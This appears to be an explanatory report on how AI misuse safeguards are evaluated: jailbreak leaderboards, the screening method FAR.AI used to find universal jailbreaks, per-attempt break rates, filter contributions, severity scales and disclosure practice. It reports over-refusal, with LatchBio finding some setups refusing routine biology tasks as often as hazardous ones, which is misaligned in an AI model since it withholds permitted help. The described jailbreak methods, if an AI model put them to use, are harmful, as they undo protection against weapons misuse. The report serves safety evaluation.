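A test of the whole system counts the attacks that get past the filters, the model's own training and any check on the reply, and end in usable help. This is closer to what a real attacker faces than a test of a filter alone, which counts the attacks that the filter blocks. But the tester sees only the final outcome and usually can't tell which part of the system produced it.

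There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Testers use at least four measures:

| Measure | What it tells an operator | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Success within a set number of attempts | How often attacks of a given kind get through | What a more persistent attacker would achieve |
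| Money or hours needed to break the system | How many attackers would probably give up | That later attackers may get the same jailbreak for nothing |
| Severity of what the attacker obtains | How much harm a break could do | How often breaks happen |
| Harmless requests refused | What the protection costs ordinary users | Whether it stops any attacks |

Whether a system seems to be improving can depend on the measure used. Xander Davies leads a team that has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he reports that the team broke every frontier system it tried, but that developers' work had made this much harder. The success rate alone would not show this improvement.

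### FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard

Timm and colleagues started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The tests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

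1. The researchers tried each combination on eight harmful requests per domain. They kept it for a given system and domain if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They tried the rest on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of them, or 75%.

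| System | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Experience made a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations worked as universal jailbreaks against Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular system.

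The four systems scored much closer together without a jailbreak. The researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times in plain words. Grok complied at least once with 15 requests, Gemini and Sol with one each, and Fable with none. Testing only plain requests would not have shown most of the difference between Gemini and Sol.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the ranking, which stayed the same whichever method the researchers used to estimate costs. The averages in the table divide total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, but an attacker needs only one and must make sure it works reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks with Grok. The full report estimates $206 for an attacker who first screens candidates on a few requests, and $954 for one who tests every candidate in full. All three figures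 assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable or Sol by random search would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. This figure is a statistical lower bound based on the number of failures. FAR.AI gives the same bound for every system and domain in which the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so the bound can't show which of these is best protected.

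The automated judges probably made the weak systems look somewhat better than they were. On 600 replies that people also labelled, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If they missed successes at that rate for every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% mark. In biology they missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and fall short. The miss rate must vary somewhat between attacks, because the same judges counted ten universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3. Still, the missed successes make it less reassuring when the judges found no universal jailbreaks in biology.

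The more serious limitation is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them on this scale would have cost too much. Days after the leaderboard launched, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. The leaderboard is good evidence that Grok and Gemini had weak safeguards, but much weaker evidence that the other two would resist a determined attacker.

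### A proposed minimum standard

FAR.AI published the results together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires developers to prevent any known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks from reliably producing practical help in the five domains. A system that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails lacks defences that other developers have described publicly and already use.

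Timm and colleagues recommend several ways to reach the standard:

- input and output filters that can decode common disguises and take earlier messages into account
- activation probes
- monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which may reveal a harmful reply before the user sees it
- training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's
- tests that combine several kinds of attack

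They advise against relying on text filters alone.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This would be reasonable, since a buyer can more easily check that a system meets a minimum standard than that it is secure. But a developer who trains a filter on the 67 published kinds of building block might pass the test without resisting much else, so FAR.AI would have to keep changing the test, which it says it will do.

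### Which part of the system stopped the attack?

On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index covering 56 models. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the first (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). If the first share counted double in a weighted average, for example, a model that refused everything would score 67, and one that handled 90% of both kinds of request correctly would score 90.

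Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's service, with its filters in place, and runs open models on its own computers without filters. A difference in scores between a closed model and an open one may therefore come from the filters, the models or both. To help distinguish these causes, the company separates refusals by the service from refusals by the model.

Even this split doesn't show how much the filter contributes. Suppose a filter blocks 80 of 100 harmful requests, the model refuses 15 of the remaining 20, and five succeed. The filter stopped 84% of the requests that failed. But if the model would have refused 90 by itself, the filter only reduced successes from ten to five.

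FAR.AI's results allow a rough check. Timm and colleagues recorded the share of plainly worded requests that each service rejected before the model generated anything. The table shows these shares, averaged over the two sets of requests. It also shows the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak if the attacker screens candidates first.

| Domain | Fable 5, blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Gemini, cost to break | Grok 4.5, blocked | Grok, cost to break |
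|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | None found | 82% | None found |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyberattacks | 100% | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Gemini's service blocked nearly all plain biology requests and almost nothing else. Biology was also the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for Gemini. Grok showed a similar pattern. This suggests that filters make a large difference, although the judges' errors in biology may explain part of the pattern.

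Sol's service rejected very few plain requests about chemistry or explosives before the model could respond, yet no universal jailbreak turned up there either. The model's training, a check on its replies, or an input filter that reacts to the way attacks disguise a request may have stopped them. Grok's service, by contrast, blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain to break. Fable's service blocked every plain request before the model could respond, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these figures what the model would have done.

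The best way to measure how much protection a filter adds is to run the same attacks with it on and off, as Anthropic's researchers did with prompts from their first bounty. Outsiders need the developer's help to do this. In April 2026, OpenAI helped the biosecurity organisation SecureBio assess two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biology filter disabled. But SecureBio was measuring what the model could do, so its assessment does not show how much protection the filter would have added.

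### Models that anyone can download

Some models have no outside filter. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a powerful Chinese model whose weights are public. Like the systems in the later leaderboard, it did well on plain requests, refusing every one. The researchers then tried three jailbreaks through DeepSeek's own service. Each worked on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain tested, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

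Two of the three jailbreaks took an attacker about 45 and 150 minutes. The third took 15 minutes because somebody had already published it on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of it to write many of the harmful requests for the leaderboard.

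DeepSeek, or any other company that hosts the model, could put a filter in front of its own service. That would protect users of those services from one another's misuse, but it would not affect copies running elsewhere, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter. The developer can't repair those copies either. Struppek and colleagues point out that once a jailbreak for such a model is public, people can keep using it indefinitely.

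Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't contain misuse by testing the model and filtering its inputs. The developer has to find weaknesses before release and train the model to resist them, although a user can undo that training.

### Breaks per attempt

The security company Gray Swan measures how often individual attack attempts succeed. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had published reports on 78 models by early December 2026. The attacks come partly from public competitions, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. The table shows the chance that one attempt obtains forbidden help from each of three models released in November.

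| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are for a single attempt. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of at least one break against Astra in the chemical test, and about a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. The earlier results on repeated attempts showed that this formula can be well off in either direction, but it illustrates how a fourfold difference on one attempt can become much less important to someone who keeps trying.

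In a twelve-day contest in November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. They succeeded 157,308 times (2.8% of attempts), and about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan had redesigned its competition for AI agents in October and was offering $300,000 in prizes.

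A system can score badly on this measure and perfectly on FAR.AI's. If 1,500 attacks each worked on 30% of requests, the success rate per attempt would be 30%, but none would count as a universal jailbreak. Which measure matters more depends on whether the attacker wants one question answered or needs help throughout a long project.

### Why the scores disagree

The cloud company Ubicloud gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, although FAR.AI's testers had got past the model's safeguards almost every time. Ubicloud used attacks from an established public benchmark, while FAR.AI used attacks its testers had picked for this model. Both results can be correct, because a system can resist a fixed list of attacks and still fail against ones chosen for it.

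Public benchmarks also stop distinguishing between systems once most of them score well. On the jailbreak tests in *aiXamine* (2026), the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5, ahead of every model tested through a developer's service, including Claude 4.5 at 98.5. A one-point gap near the top of the scale is weak evidence of which model would better resist new attacks. Qwen's score also applies only while its weights are unchanged.

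Commercial leaderboards also contradict one another. The security company F5 ranked GPT-5.4 fourth for security on its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, while 0DIN, which tests models on known exploits, ranked the same model as the most at risk, with 492 of 1,385 attacks succeeding. The companies use different attacks and define success differently. A developer's position can also change quickly between versions. In August 2026, F5 (2026) placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among its new entries, much as FAR.AI had, but Grok 4.7 is third on the later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

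A system's score can change even when its developer has not released a new version. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that results on its biology test shift from one day to the next, and SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers keep adjusting their safeguards. A published score therefore measures one service on one date, and the developer may since have repaired a weakness that lowered it or relaxed a strict filter that raised it.

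Tests that count only refusals can reward the wrong behaviour. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compared 61 routine research tasks with 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones. A filter that behaved this way could score very well on openly harmful requests, because they contain the obvious words, and still be of little use to a biologist or against a careful attacker. LatchBio acknowledged in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that its benchmark could not separate the classifiers' effect from that of other safeguards.

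### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

All of these leaderboards give equal weight to every break that the judge accepts. FAR.AI's judges checked whether a reply was specific and relevant, but not whether its contents were accurate or would give an attacker anything new.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale is based on how much capability a jailbreak provides, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. It is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

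These criteria resemble those in a draft that Anthropic had published in July for jailbreaks involving cyberattacks. The draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- **Breadth:** How many different targets or tasks does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponization:** How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
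- **Discoverability:** How easily could an attacker find it?

The total determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if no fix is available, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that provides no capability gain gets level 0 regardless of its other scores.

This makes severity depend on the date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Before Log4Shell became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would get level 0.

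The rule is sensible, but the result depends heavily on what the grader assumes attackers can already do. Anthropic used much the same reasoning in June when it judged the bypass found at Amazon to be minor. The US government took the bypass far more seriously. A shared scale would at least show where two such judgements differ. It would be more convincing if someone other than the developer did the grading.

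### How much developers now depend on filters

Whether a developer can release a model now depends partly on its filters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Four months earlier, FAR.AI had failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but a filter that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one, which can do more harm each time the filter fails.

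Developers also use filters in place of checks they can't yet make. Anthropic's July account divides cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, high-risk uses that could help either attackers or defenders, low-risk uses of the same kind, and benign uses. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the high-risk group, even though it includes work that security professionals do every day. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking these requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Much of the over-blocking here comes from not knowing who is asking, and a more accurate classifier would not fix that.

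OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now prepares safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A filter's test results could form part of a safety case, but the reviewers work for OpenAI, which wants to release the model.

### What outsiders cannot see

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must agree in writing to keep their findings secret, even after the company fixes the flaw. The companies grade the reports themselves and don't show participants the criteria. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a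 universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the government's intervention in June and would like the same rules for biology and chemistry.

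Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers, so the two writers have an interest in more outside testing. But the problem they describe directly affects the test-and-filter defence. The filter doesn't improve if the tester can't reach the engineers, and only one company's filter improves if a jailbreak works on several companies' models but a secrecy agreement prevents the tester from telling the others.

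They propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports all year, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer and allow publication after a fixed period. It would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long the repairs take. Software security has had such a body since 1988. For AI systems, the time from report to repair is one of the most useful figures an outsider could have, but only the developers currently know it.
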